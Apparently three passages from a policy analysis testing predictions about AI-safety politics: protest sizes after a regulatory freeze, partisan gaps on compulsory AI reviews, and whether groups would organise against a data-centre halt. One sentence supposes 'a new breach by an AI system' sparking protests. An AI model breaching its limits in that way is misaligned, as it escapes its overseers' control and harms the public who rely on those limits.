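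The prediction about protests comes from the freeze, when official concessions made a danger seem less urgent. Crowd sizes are easy to dispute. *One year of PauseAI UK* put the February 2026 march in London at around 300 people, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described "thousands". The same independent observers would therefore have to count every year. Even then, a decline would mean little if American protests stay as small as the London march was by PauseAI's count. A new breach by an AI system could also bring people out to protest regardless of what the auditors had published. Anyone who makes this prediction should decide in advance whether such an event would excuse a failed prediction.

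In 2026, the parties' voters were 12 points apart on compulsory reviews. The gap on abortion grew by 24 points in nineteen years. At that pace, the gap on AI would widen by only about five points by 2030, and sampling error could hide a change that small. The prediction therefore depends on a presidential campaign dividing voters much faster than the parties divided over abortion. If candidates took opposite sides and the gap barely moved, AI safety might be an issue on which voters do not take their views from their party.

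The prediction about data centres is based on Wise Use, whose member groups multiplied after years of restrictions on federal land. Requiring dues excludes lists of names like Build American AI's. Two years may be too short, since Wise Use took much longer to appear after the Wilderness Act. But builders and towns would feel a halt in construction within months, and AI companies already have the money to help them organise. If no independent group formed even then, accelerationism would probably remain a lobby.
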